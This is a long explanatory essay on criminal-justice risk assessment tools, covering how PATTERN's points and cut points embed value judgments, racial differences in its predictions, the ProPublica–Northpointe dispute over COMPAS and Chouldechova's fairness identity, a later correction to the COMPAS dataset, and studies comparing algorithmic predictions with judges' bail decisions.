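The three-year window is another choice. Among men whom PATTERN rated medium risk on the general scale, 35 percent had a new arrest or a return to prison within one year, 50 percent within two and 59 percent within three. Whether such a man is more likely than not to fail therefore depends on the period. The window matters much less for ranking people, since the AUC of the men's general scale was 0.75 at one year and 0.775 at three. But developers who need a percentage have to decide how far ahead the government may look when it restricts someone.

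### Which facts may count

PATTERN has four scales, with separate scales for men and women for each of its two predictions. Three invented prisoners show how the general scales work. All three are serving time for a nonviolent offense, have broken no prison rules and have completed no programs.

| Fact | Man, 24 | Woman, 24 | Man, 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| Four to six criminal history points | 16 | 16 | 16 |
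| High school diploma | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| No need for drug treatment | −6 | −9 | −6 |
| Total | 43 | 31 | 8 |
| Category | Medium | Low | Low |

Only the young man falls outside the lower-risk group. If he finishes two programs, he loses six points and becomes low risk. If he does nothing until he turns 26, he loses seven points. Age can add 35 points to a man's score, while completing eleven or more programs takes off 12. The evidence supports giving age a large weight, since older people reoffend less. Some people may still object on moral grounds that nobody chooses his age, or that courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency.

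Sonja Starr, also a law professor, argues in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014) that basing sentences on demographic and socioeconomic facts violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and is bad policy. She calls it discrimination "sanitized by scientific language". On this view, if two people commit the same crime and have the same record, the state should not punish one of them more for lacking a job or diploma, even if people without them reoffend more often on average. The Supreme Court took a similar view of poverty in *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983). It held that a court may not automatically jail a probationer for failing to pay a fine he cannot afford, and it rejected the state's suggestion that his poverty made him likely to commit crimes.

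The legal scholars Eaglin cites disagree about how far the argument goes. J.C. Oleson considers risk-based sentencing constitutional and Dawinder Sidhu does not, while Melissa Hamilton criticizes it as prejudicial and unreliable. PATTERN avoids part of Starr's objection because it leaves out income, employment and neighborhood, all of which OxRec uses, and because it affects when people leave prison, not the sentence a judge imposes. But it counts education, and a woman who has no diploma and isn't studying for one scores six points more than a woman who has one.

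Whether a tool should use sex is harder to judge, because leaving it out would also hurt people. In the 2019 group, 47 percent of men and 31 percent of women had a new arrest or a return to prison within three years. A single scale that ignored sex would tend to overstate women's risk. The Bureau therefore uses separate scales and cut points for men and women, and the woman in the table is rated low risk on the same record that puts a man at medium risk.

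The same reasoning would lead to separate scales for each race, since the National Institute of Justice also finds that people of different races with equal scores have different rates of recidivism. The Justice Department doesn't do this, and American courts would almost certainly strike down a scale that gave points for race. The statistical argument is of the same kind in both cases, but they are treated differently because of a legal and moral judgment that classifying people by race is worse.

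Criminal history is the least controversial predictor, but it involves value judgments too. A man with 13 or more criminal history points gets 40 points on PATTERN's general scale, more than for any other fact and over a third of the maximum score of 109. PATTERN uses the same criminal history categories as the federal sentencing guidelines, which generally recommend longer sentences for people with longer records. The same convictions can therefore lengthen a prisoner's sentence and then delay his release. Someone who thinks punishment should fit the present crime will see this as punishing him twice for the old ones, while someone who wants the most accurate score will want to keep the predictor, because past offending is among the best guides to future arrests.

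Relying on criminal history also has unequal effects. In the 2019 group, 33 percent of white men but only 12 percent of Black men fell in the lowest criminal history category. Some of that gap may reflect differences in policing. Removing the predictor would probably narrow the racial gap in scores but make the predictions less accurate. How much accuracy to give up for a narrower gap is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the data.

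Evidence can sometimes settle whether a risk tool should include an item. Some tools score a person's attitudes or friendships. Karp (2023) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that these items are only weakly correlated with recidivism and have even lowered the predictive validity of the tools that use them. If she is right, developers should drop them whatever their values, because the items are intrusive and make predictions worse. The choice is harder for facts that do predict recidivism, such as sex and education, because either keeping or dropping them has drawbacks.

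### Deriving the cut point

Developers must decide how much risk is enough to act on. Let p be the chance that a person will reoffend, F the harm of restricting somebody who would not have reoffended (a false positive), and N the harm of releasing somebody who does reoffend (a false negative). Suppose that correct decisions do no harm.

Restricting the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Releasing him is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × N. Restriction is the cheaper option when

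p × N > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + N)

If a wrongful release and a wrongful restriction are equally bad, the cut point is 50 percent. If a wrongful release is ten times worse, the cut point is 1/11, or about 9 percent, and officials should restrict people who will very probably do nothing wrong. If a wrongful restriction is ten times worse, the cut point is 10/11, or about 91 percent. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about guilt for past crimes, but applying his ratio to future crimes also gives a cut point of about 91 percent.

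The ratio cannot come from a dataset, because it compares one person's lost months of freedom with another person's injury. Research can inform other parts of the calculation, such as how well restriction works. The formula assumes that restriction always prevents the offense. If it prevents only half of the offenses, the benefit of restricting a reoffender falls to N/2, and with equal costs the cut point rises from 50 to 67 percent.

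The 2019 data show how much depends on the ratio. The table applies three possible lines to the general scale for all 35,136 men, counting a man as a reoffender if he was arrested again or returned to prison within three years. The last three columns give the weighted total of all the mistakes, with each less serious mistake counting as one.

| Line between | False positives | False negatives | Cost if equal | Cost if N is ten times F | Cost if F is ten times N |
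|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and low | 15,460 | 346 | 15,806 | 18,920 | 154,946 |
| Low and medium (the real line) | 5,393 | 4,963 | 10,356 | 55,023 | 58,893 |
| Medium and high | 1,864 | 10,016 | 11,880 | 102,024 | 28,656 |

Each of the three lines is best under one set of values. The Bureau's line is best if the two mistakes are about equally bad. The men and their scores are the same in every column.

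One can work backward from the actual cutoff between low and medium risk to the ratio that would justify it. Among men on the general scale, 31 percent of the low group and 59 percent of the medium group reoffended by this definition. If risk rises steadily with the score, a man at the boundary has a risk between those figures. By the formula, that makes a false negative between 0.7 and 2.2 times as bad as a false positive. On the violent scale the low and medium rates are 10 and 21 percent, which makes a false negative between 3.7 and 8.7 times as bad. It is reasonable to worry more about missing a violent crime than about missing a shoplifting arrest, but whether missing a violent crime is four or nine times as bad as a false positive is open to argument.

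The names of the categories also involve a choice. Congress required four, called minimum, low, medium and high. On PATTERN, 31 percent of men with a "low" general risk had a new arrest or went back to prison, while only 21 percent of women with a "high" violent risk had a new arrest for violence. The second figure is rough because that group had only 56 women. Both labels are defensible, because violence is worse and rarer, but they can mislead in the same way as the labels on the Dutch tools.

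### What officials do with each category

A risk category affects a prisoner only through the rules attached to it. Eligible federal prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15, or about two more months of credit for each year served. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the Bureau will apply their credits. For the 24-year-old man in the example, finishing two programs or turning 26 changes how both rules apply to him.

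GAO found that in August 2025 the Bureau had 48 programs meant to reduce reoffending and 73 other approved activities, but that only ten of the programs and one of the activities lower a prisoner's score when completed. Some courses that lower scores, such as Adult Continuing Education, are not among those the Bureau classes as reducing recidivism. Developers included these courses because people who complete them reoffend less. That may be because the courses work or because more motivated prisoners take them, and the difference matters if the score is supposed to reward change.

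People disagree about the purpose of punishment. In *Predictive Analytics' Punishment Mismatch*, Eaglin lists four standard aims, which are retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. If the aim is purely retribution, a risk score should not be used, because what someone may do later doesn't affect the punishment they deserve for a past crime. If the aim is rehabilitation, she argues, the score should guide treatment but not the length of punishment.

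The First Step Act mixes rehabilitation and incapacitation. Under Bureau policy, staff consider higher risk a reason to give someone a program place sooner, which suits rehabilitation because people at higher risk have more room to improve. But the law gives lower-risk prisoners a larger reward for the same period of participation, which suits incapacitation. Congress could have rewarded everyone at the same rate, or offered the largest incentive to those whose change would prevent the most crime.

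Officials can also treat a risk category as allowing a decision rather than requiring it. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, examines Virginia, where a low score on the state's Nonviolent Risk Assessment makes a defendant eligible for an alternative to prison. About 46 percent of the defendants covered by the tool scored low. Judges gave 42 percent of those defendants an alternative, and the rate varied very widely between judges. Most judges in a survey agreed that risk should matter at sentencing, but most also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives, such as treatment programs, to which low-scoring defendants could be diverted.

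### Errors and racial differences in PATTERN

Some of PATTERN's problems were simply mistakes. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported discrepancies in how the developers scored, coded and specified the predictors. The Bureau corrected the scoring errors on its forms, but the Justice Department put off re-estimating the weights until it had consulted experts and the attorney general had approved a plan. Researchers then rebuilt the tool from corrected data as version 1.3, which the Department adopted in April 2022. NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, a summary of NPR's reporting, says thousands of prisoners were in the wrong category, while the ACLU puts the number in the tens of thousands.

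One discrepancy remained in the 2024 revalidation. PATTERN's developers treated prisoners on a waiting list for a high school equivalency course as not enrolled, while the Bureau treats them as enrolled. The difference is worth one point on the general scale for a man and three for a woman. It's partly a mistake, because the weights came from the developers' definition, and partly a question of fairness, because prisoners don't control how long the list is.

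Correcting the arithmetic did not remove the racial differences. The 2024 revalidation compared people of different races who had the same score. The figures below, for the general scale, show how much more or less likely each group was than white people of the same sex to be arrested again or returned to prison within three years.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 points less likely | 7.9 points less likely |
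| Hispanic | 4.3 points less likely | 4.4 points less likely |
| Asian | 9.3 points less likely | 9.9 points less likely |
| Native American | 12.5 points more likely | 11.1 points more likely |

The figure for Asian women rests on 96 people and is not statistically significant. A Black man and a white man with 45 points are both rated medium risk, but the Black man is less likely to reoffend, as the tool defines reoffending. The gap for Black men and women was larger than in the group released a year earlier. These comparisons use arrests, so uneven policing could make the true gap even larger. The violent scale errs in the opposite direction for Black men, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence.

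In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut points on the general scales. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that the Department expected this to make many more Black and Hispanic men eligible for benefits, though the tool continued to overestimate reoffending by Black women. The change was a legitimate use of discretion, but it affected only how many people of each race fall on either side of the line, not what a given score means. The National Institute of Justice calls racial differences in how many people fall on each side "differential impact" and racial differences in what a score means "differential prediction", and treats only differential prediction as bias. That position is defensible, but it is a choice among definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once.

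Fixing the second kind would require changing the predictors, the weights or the outcome. Researchers are still looking at options, including the reconviction measure, but version 1.3 was the latest when GAO published its audit in January 2026.

### Silent choices and written ones

Defenders of risk tools can accept nearly all of this and still prefer them, because judges make predictions anyway. In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), which Eaglin quotes, the Supreme Court called prediction of future crime "an essential element in many of the decisions" that courts and parole boards make. A judge who detains everyone she believes has more than a one in ten chance of reoffending is treating a wrongful release as nine times as bad as a wrongful detention, though she may never have thought of it that way. Her ratio may shift from one defendant to the next, and she may also count youth, poverty or race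 without noticing. Without the tool, the value judgments remain and are much harder to find.

By contrast, people can contest a written choice. Outsiders could object to PATTERN's cut points because the government had published them, and the Department changed them after scholars and advocates pressed it. Defense lawyers post the current point values in NACDL's *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, so a prisoner or his lawyer can check a score by hand. The calculation in the cost table above could not be done for a judge's intuition.

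This defense doesn't cover a tool with a secret formula, such as COMPAS, and publication alone isn't enough. Eaglin wants tools to be open to inspection, accessible and understandable to the community that will live under them, and the public to be involved while developers are still making the choices. Officials consulted the public on PATTERN, but the overprediction for Black prisoners has appeared in every version since 2019.

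Individual prisoners have less leverage than advocacy groups. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a man serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery argued that PATTERN did not comply with the law that created it and that he was losing credits as a result. A judge in the Western District of Virginia granted the government's motion to dismiss.

A choice written into a tool can also harm more people than one judge's choice. If a judge sets her threshold too low, the harm is limited to her courtroom, and a defendant with another judge may do better. A badly placed threshold in PATTERN affects every eligible federal prisoner at once, as its scoring errors did. But a single correction can help all of them, if someone with authority agrees to make it.

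Even in PATTERN, the most important value judgment is not written down. The scoring guide shows that the medium category for men begins at 40 points, but not how many prisoners the Department is willing to hold longer than necessary to prevent one new arrest. A critic has to infer that ratio from the recidivism tables, which narrow it only to somewhere between 0.7 and 2.2 on the general scale.

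## Why did both sides of the COMPAS dispute say the data supported them?

The Justice Department considers PATTERN biased if the same score means different things for different races. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, applied another standard to COMPAS, the commercial tool that had rated Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, and set off the best-known argument about risk scores. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. The company that sells COMPAS analyzed the same data and denied any racial bias. Both sides calculated correctly, but neither had noticed a mistake in the data file they used.

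### What COMPAS asks and reports

Northpointe, now called equivant, built COMPAS around 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in by staff from criminal records. Race is not an input, but the company told ProPublica that its secret formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job. After a 2018 study compared the tool with untrained people, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

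Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Each defendant gets separate scores for reoffending, violence and missing court, on a scale from 1 to 10. The company labels 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High".

### How ProPublica tested the scores

Angwin and colleagues opened their story with two thefts. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80, then dropped them when a woman ran after the pair. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, shoplifted tools worth $86 and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden, whose record consisted of juvenile misdemeanors, an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Any tool that ranks people imperfectly will produce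 such pairs, so the case against COMPAS depends on how often it made these errors across many defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes that count. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded criminal records up to April 1, 2016, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth, the method that causes mix-ups in private background checks. They found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases.

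ProPublica's reporters counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They chose two years because Northpointe's guide says the COMPAS score predicts a new offense over that period. For the main comparison, they dropped people with less than two years of information, which left 7,214 people. They also combined "Medium" and "High" scores into one higher-risk group because the guide says supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

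| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared their COMPAS ratings. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had been rated higher-risk, a false positive rate of 45 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23 percent. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low-risk, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants.

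The story also reported a statistical test that "isolated the effect of race", in which Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher rating than white defendants with similar histories. That figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge and has no priors and no later arrest. His estimated chance of a higher rating is 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. With five priors, the chances are 45 and 57 percent, a relative difference of about a quarter. The test sorted ages into three broad bands and left out schooling and employment, both of which the formula includes, so it can't show whether race or something associated with race produced the difference.

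### The company's answer

Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. The company grouped defendants by rating instead of by outcome. Of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher-risk, 1,369 (63 percent) had a new arrest, compared with 505 of the 854 white defendants with that rating (59 percent). A judge who saw "higher risk" on a report could therefore draw much the same conclusion about a defendant of either race. Statisticians call the share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest the positive predictive value, and its equality across groups predictive parity.

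Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both sides' claims and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated, meaning that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to similar rates of new arrests for Black and white defendants. It also had predictive parity when high risk was defined as any score above 4, as ProPublica did, or above a higher cutoff. But among people rated low, 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 29 percent of white defendants. This difference is in the opposite direction from the alleged bias against Black defendants.

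### Why both can be right

Chouldechova showed that the gap in false positives follows from predictive parity whenever two groups have different base rates. Her proof rests on an identity, an equation that is true of any set of yes-or-no predictions:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate: of people with no new arrest, the share whom the tool flagged.
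- p is the base rate: the share of the whole group with a new arrest.
- PPV is the positive predictive value: of the people flagged, the share with a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate: of people with a new arrest, the share whom the tool did not flag.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest. The tool misses 40 percent of them and flags the other 300. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, so the tool also flagged 200 people with no new arrest. There are 500 such people in the group, so the false positive rate is 40 percent.

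In the second group, 400 people have a new arrest, and the tool flags 240 of them. It also flags 160 of the 600 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 27 percent. The tool flags the same share of people who have a new arrest in both groups, and its warnings are equally reliable, but people with no new arrest are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two terms of the equation are the same for both. If their base rates differ, p / (1 − p) differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The exception is a tool whose warnings are never wrong, because a PPV of 1 makes the false positive rate zero for both groups.

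In Broward County the recorded base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Putting the white base rate into the equation with Black defendants' PPV and FNR lowers the Black false positive rate from 45 to 27 percent. Putting the Black base rate in with white defendants' PPV and FNR raises the white false positive rate from 23 to 38 percent. By this arithmetic, the difference in base rates accounts for between 15 and 17 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates.

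Changing the cutoff for a high-risk rating does not remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only the "High" scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating. A county could equalize the false positive rates by using a stricter cutoff for one race, but then two people with the same score and the same chance of a new arrest would get different ratings. The identity also applies to judges who sort defendants into risky and safe, so a judge whose warnings are equally reliable for both races will produce unequal error rates.

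### What the arithmetic leaves open

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The equation shows which standards conflict, but a county still has to decide which one to give up. That decision should depend partly on what happens to people rated high risk.

Alexandra Chouldechova works out the effect of a policy that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The average difference in penalty between two groups equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties times the gap in the rates at which the tool rates the groups high risk. If a high rating added 12 months in Broward, Black defendants who were not arrested again would on average serve about two and a half months more than white defendants who were not arrested again. If a high rating brought treatment or housing instead, the same scores would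 favor Black defendants, and white defendants who went on to reoffend would miss out on help more often.

Supporters of comparing false positive rates can argue that it reflects the position of the person with most to lose, someone who will do nothing wrong. But a group's false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose Broward's police began booking another 1,000 Black residents for trivial matters, and all of them got low scores and were not arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would drop from 45 to 29 percent, even though the change would harm the 1,000 people booked and COMPAS would treat nobody better.

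The company's standard is useful to a judge, who needs to know what a rating means for the person in front of her. But a score can mean the same thing for everyone and still rest on a bad measure. The hypothetical tool that rated everyone from Riverside high risk was perfectly calibrated for rearrest, though Riverside's residents offended no more than Hillside's.

### The 998 extra reoffenders

Fairness researchers eagerly used ProPublica's published files, but few examined them closely. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the date each defendant was scored and found that the two-year file could not be right.

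The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so the reporters had two full years of follow-up only for people scored by April 1, 2014. They correctly removed people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but kept those who had been arrested again. The file therefore contains 998 people scored in the last nine months of 2014, all of them reoffenders.

ProPublica had kept 44 percent more reoffenders in its data than it should have. Barenstein removed the extra ones, which cut the dataset from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. He also repeated the comparison by race.

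| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| New arrest among those rated higher | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| No new arrest among those rated low | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The overall false negative rate hardly changes, since COMPAS had rated 62 percent of the 998 as higher risk, compared with 63 percent of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

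Correcting the error changes other figures on both sides. The story said that 61 percent of the people whom COMPAS deemed likely to reoffend had a new arrest, but the corrected figure is 52 percent, about an even chance. The company had used the same file without spotting the error, and its evidence for predictive parity gets a little weaker because the gap between the races grows from four points to six. The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that any single score misleads judges about one race. White defendants cluster at the low end of the scale and Black defendants are spread evenly along it, so Black defendants in the higher-risk group probably have a larger share of 8s, 9s and 10s.

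Barenstein thinks the mistake may matter little in practice, because the company is unlikely to have made the same mistake when it built COMPAS. He notes that his cutoff could be slightly too late, since some people spent part of the two years in jail, but an earlier cutoff gave similar results.

### Errors that no one can subtract

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the problems go well beyond one processing mistake. They sort errors in pretrial datasets by the part of the data they affect.

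Besides label bias, critics of the Broward County data object to how missed hearings are interpreted. Courts treat them as a sign that someone might flee, but surveys show that people often miss court because of work, scheduling or transport. Critics also object to the two-year window. A pretrial score is supposed to cover only the period until the case ends, but the window also counts arrests long after that. This criticism applies to the county as much as to ProPublica, since COMPAS's developer designed the score for two years and the county used it for pretrial release.

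The data on race may also be unreliable. The sheriff's office supplied the racial categories and listed Hispanic as a race, although it is usually treated as an ethnicity. Bao and colleagues cite research on other criminal justice data in which officers recorded the same people's race inconsistently, except for people they designated as Black. If the same happened in Broward, the white group in the comparison is less clearly defined than it appears in the table.

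The predictors also depend on judgment. One COMPAS question asks whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighborhood, and two people on the same street may answer differently. Counts of past convictions may include conduct that is no longer a crime. Like the data behind the PSA, these data also leave out people who stayed in jail. If those people often had the highest scores, the data understate how well the tool separates risky defendants from safe ones.

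The size of these errors is unknown, so nobody can correct for them as Barenstein did for the extra reoffenders. Bao and colleagues conclude that computer scientists should stop using the COMPAS file as an all-purpose test of new fairness methods. They describe researchers adding it to a paper within a week because reviewers expect it. They also describe papers that treated a high-risk rating as the outcome a defendant would want, because programmers call that label "positive".

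### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many researchers inferred from the identity that accuracy and fairness conflict in practice. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that, except in trivial cases, nobody can maximize both at the same time. Critics of fairness rules add that the accuracy lost to those rules means releasing more people who will commit crimes.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that some of this lost accuracy is only lost agreement with biased arrest data. Their logic is sound, but whether fairness can be achieved without losing real accuracy depends on how large the bias is and how far a fairness rule goes. Their evidence on both points is weaker than their conclusion requires.

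They begin by estimating that race itself raises COMPAS scores by 12 to 19 percent among otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables has no measure of it, such as a count of prior arrests or convictions. The list includes sex, birth year, marital status, custody status and the agency that did the assessment. Critics of ProPublica had attributed much of the gap to prior arrests, so an estimate that leaves them out can't settle the matter.

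They also say the company trained COMPAS on the file, and report that a standard model trained on it makes the racial gap worse. The company has not made its training data public. The file holds the scores COMPAS gave people in Broward, so their model learned to imitate COMPAS, not to predict crime. Yes-or-no predictions also tend to exaggerate group differences. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another are labeled high-risk, and a model's only input is each person's group, its most accurate prediction is to label everyone in the first group high-risk and no one in the second.

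Their test of fairness rules is more informative. They built their own models and applied two rules. Demographic parity requires the model to rate equal shares of each group as low risk, and equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates. They compared the predictions with new arrests, using the corrected version of ProPublica's data. The results cover 1,244 people, of whom 441 had a new arrest. The table shows these results recalculated to make mistakes in either direction easy to see.

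| Model | Black people rated high risk | Others rated high risk | Rated high, no new arrest | Rated low, new arrest | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before parity rule | 35% | 13% | 90 | 231 | 321 |
| With parity rule | 2% | 1% | 3 | 421 | 424 |
| Before odds rule | 48% | 22% | 141 | 151 | 292 |
| With odds rule | 25% | 10% | 39 | 261 | 300 |

The model with the parity rule achieved equality by rating about 98 percent of both groups low risk. Rating everyone low risk would have produced 441 mistakes, only 17 more than the model made. A county might reasonably prefer that to a biased score, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say their results could support abandoning such predictions. But that is a reason not to use the tool, and it doesn't show that a fair tool can predict as well as an unfair one.

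They call the results for the two rules equivalent, but the results under the odds rule support their case much better. Total mistakes rose only from 292 to 300. The model wrongly rated 102 fewer people high risk and missed 110 more people who had a new arrest. As with PATTERN's cut points, whether that was a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they are equally bad, fairness added almost no harm.

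Even this model did not equalize the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, it wrongly rated 7.5 percent of Black people and 2.7 percent of others as high risk. Its high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, with 83 percent of the Black people and 81 percent of the others rated high risk arrested again. Because the base rates differed, the identity made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

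Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a fairness rule could overcorrect, but say that it does not reduce safety as long as it corrects by no more than the bias in the arrests. They estimate the bias at 12 to 19 percent, while the parity rule cut the share of Black people rated high risk from 35 to 2 percent. Arrest data also miss most offenses. Some people in the table with no new arrest will have committed unsolved crimes, so biased labels can lead to underestimates of the harm from low ratings as well as overestimates.

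Their premise is also a problem for equalized odds, the better of the two rules. Equalized odds counts a prediction as a mistake when it doesn't match whether the person was rearrested, so if rearrest is a biased measure, equalizing the error rates does not make them equal for actual offending. Bao and colleagues cite research showing that imposing a fairness rule on labels biased in this way can make a model both less accurate and less fair when judged by the true outcome. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it ignores the outcome. But to defend it as accurate, a county would have to assume that equal shares of each group will go on to offend, which it cannot confirm from arrest records.

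## Do the tools predict better than judges, and do they improve decisions?

Supporters' best argument for risk tools is that judges rely on the same flawed records. A dismissed charge still listed as open distorts a judge's assessment as well as a formula's score, and a judge has no more information about unsolved crimes than a formula does. On this view, the fair test is whether a formula makes better use of flawed records than a judge does.

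Passing that test would not be enough to help anyone, because judges may ignore an accurate tool, or follow it without any change in crime, jail numbers or racial gaps. In their 2026 survey, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the evidence to the stages of testing a drug, which must first prove safe, then beat a placebo, and finally improve patients' health on a large scale. Researchers have studied the accuracy of risk tools far more than their effects.

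### How judges use a file

Judges say they weigh many facts when they set bail, but experiments and court records suggest that they often rely on very few. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in data from two British courts. An older American study found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In other experiments, judges stayed too close to a number they had just seen, or neglected base rates.

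None of this proves that judges predict badly, because a rule of thumb can be surprisingly accurate. Judges also have information that the formula lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. These might be useful clues or noise, and only a direct comparison of predictions can show which.

### Volunteers against COMPAS

In the best-known comparison, from 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth gave volunteers with no legal training short descriptions of defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The volunteers and COMPAS were each right about 65 percent of the time, according to Route Fifty's *Study* (2018). A formula with only two predictors did as well as COMPAS.

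An accuracy of 65 percent is less impressive than it sounds. With the 998 extra reoffenders removed from ProPublica's Broward County data, a prediction that nobody would be arrested again is correct 64 percent of the time. Researchers prefer the AUC because that kind of guess has high accuracy whenever most people do not reoffend.

The volunteers also had an advantage no judge has, because the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right. A judge may hear months later that someone she released was arrested, but she never learns what the people she detained would have done. In two later studies, one by Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem and one by Biswas and colleagues, people got no feedback and their predictions were considerably worse. Goel and colleagues add that volunteers in such experiments see a few relevant facts in the same format every time, while a judge has to pick them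 out of police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments.

Dressel and Farid's experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary intuition is as good as a formula in a real courtroom. Their comparison between COMPAS and the two-predictor formula is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the volunteers. It suggests that very little information is enough to achieve most of a commercial tool's predictive accuracy.

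### Real judges against a formula

Comparing a formula with judges' decisions is harder, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have been rearrested if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) approached this problem using bail cases that a court had randomly assigned to judges.

An invented example shows why that helps. Two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one releases 70. Researchers can see what all 90 did after release, so they use the formula to pick the 20 riskiest and count those 20 as jailed. That leaves 70 released defendants to compare with the strict judge's 70. If the formula's 70 miss fewer hearings, the formula chose better than the strict judge.

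Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. Many errors were linked to the current charge, because judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, the researchers' formula could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, and could also reduce racial disparities.

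These are the best numbers that supporters have, but "crime" here mainly means missing a court date. The formula was a machine-learning model that the researchers built for the study, and it is far more complex than the PSA. The simulation also assumes that judges would do whatever the model recommended.

Later findings are more mixed. Rambachan reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but letting it decide every case did so only under some assumptions about what a court values. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some of them outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges involving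 an adult victim. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct.

In the most direct comparison, the PSA predicted less accurately than judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges could choose between a signature bond (a promise to return to court), a small cash bond and a large one. Following the PSA alone would have produced more mistakes about who would reoffend than the judges made by themselves, particularly more false positives. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a formula can outpredict judges, but the one a county has adopted won't necessarily do so.

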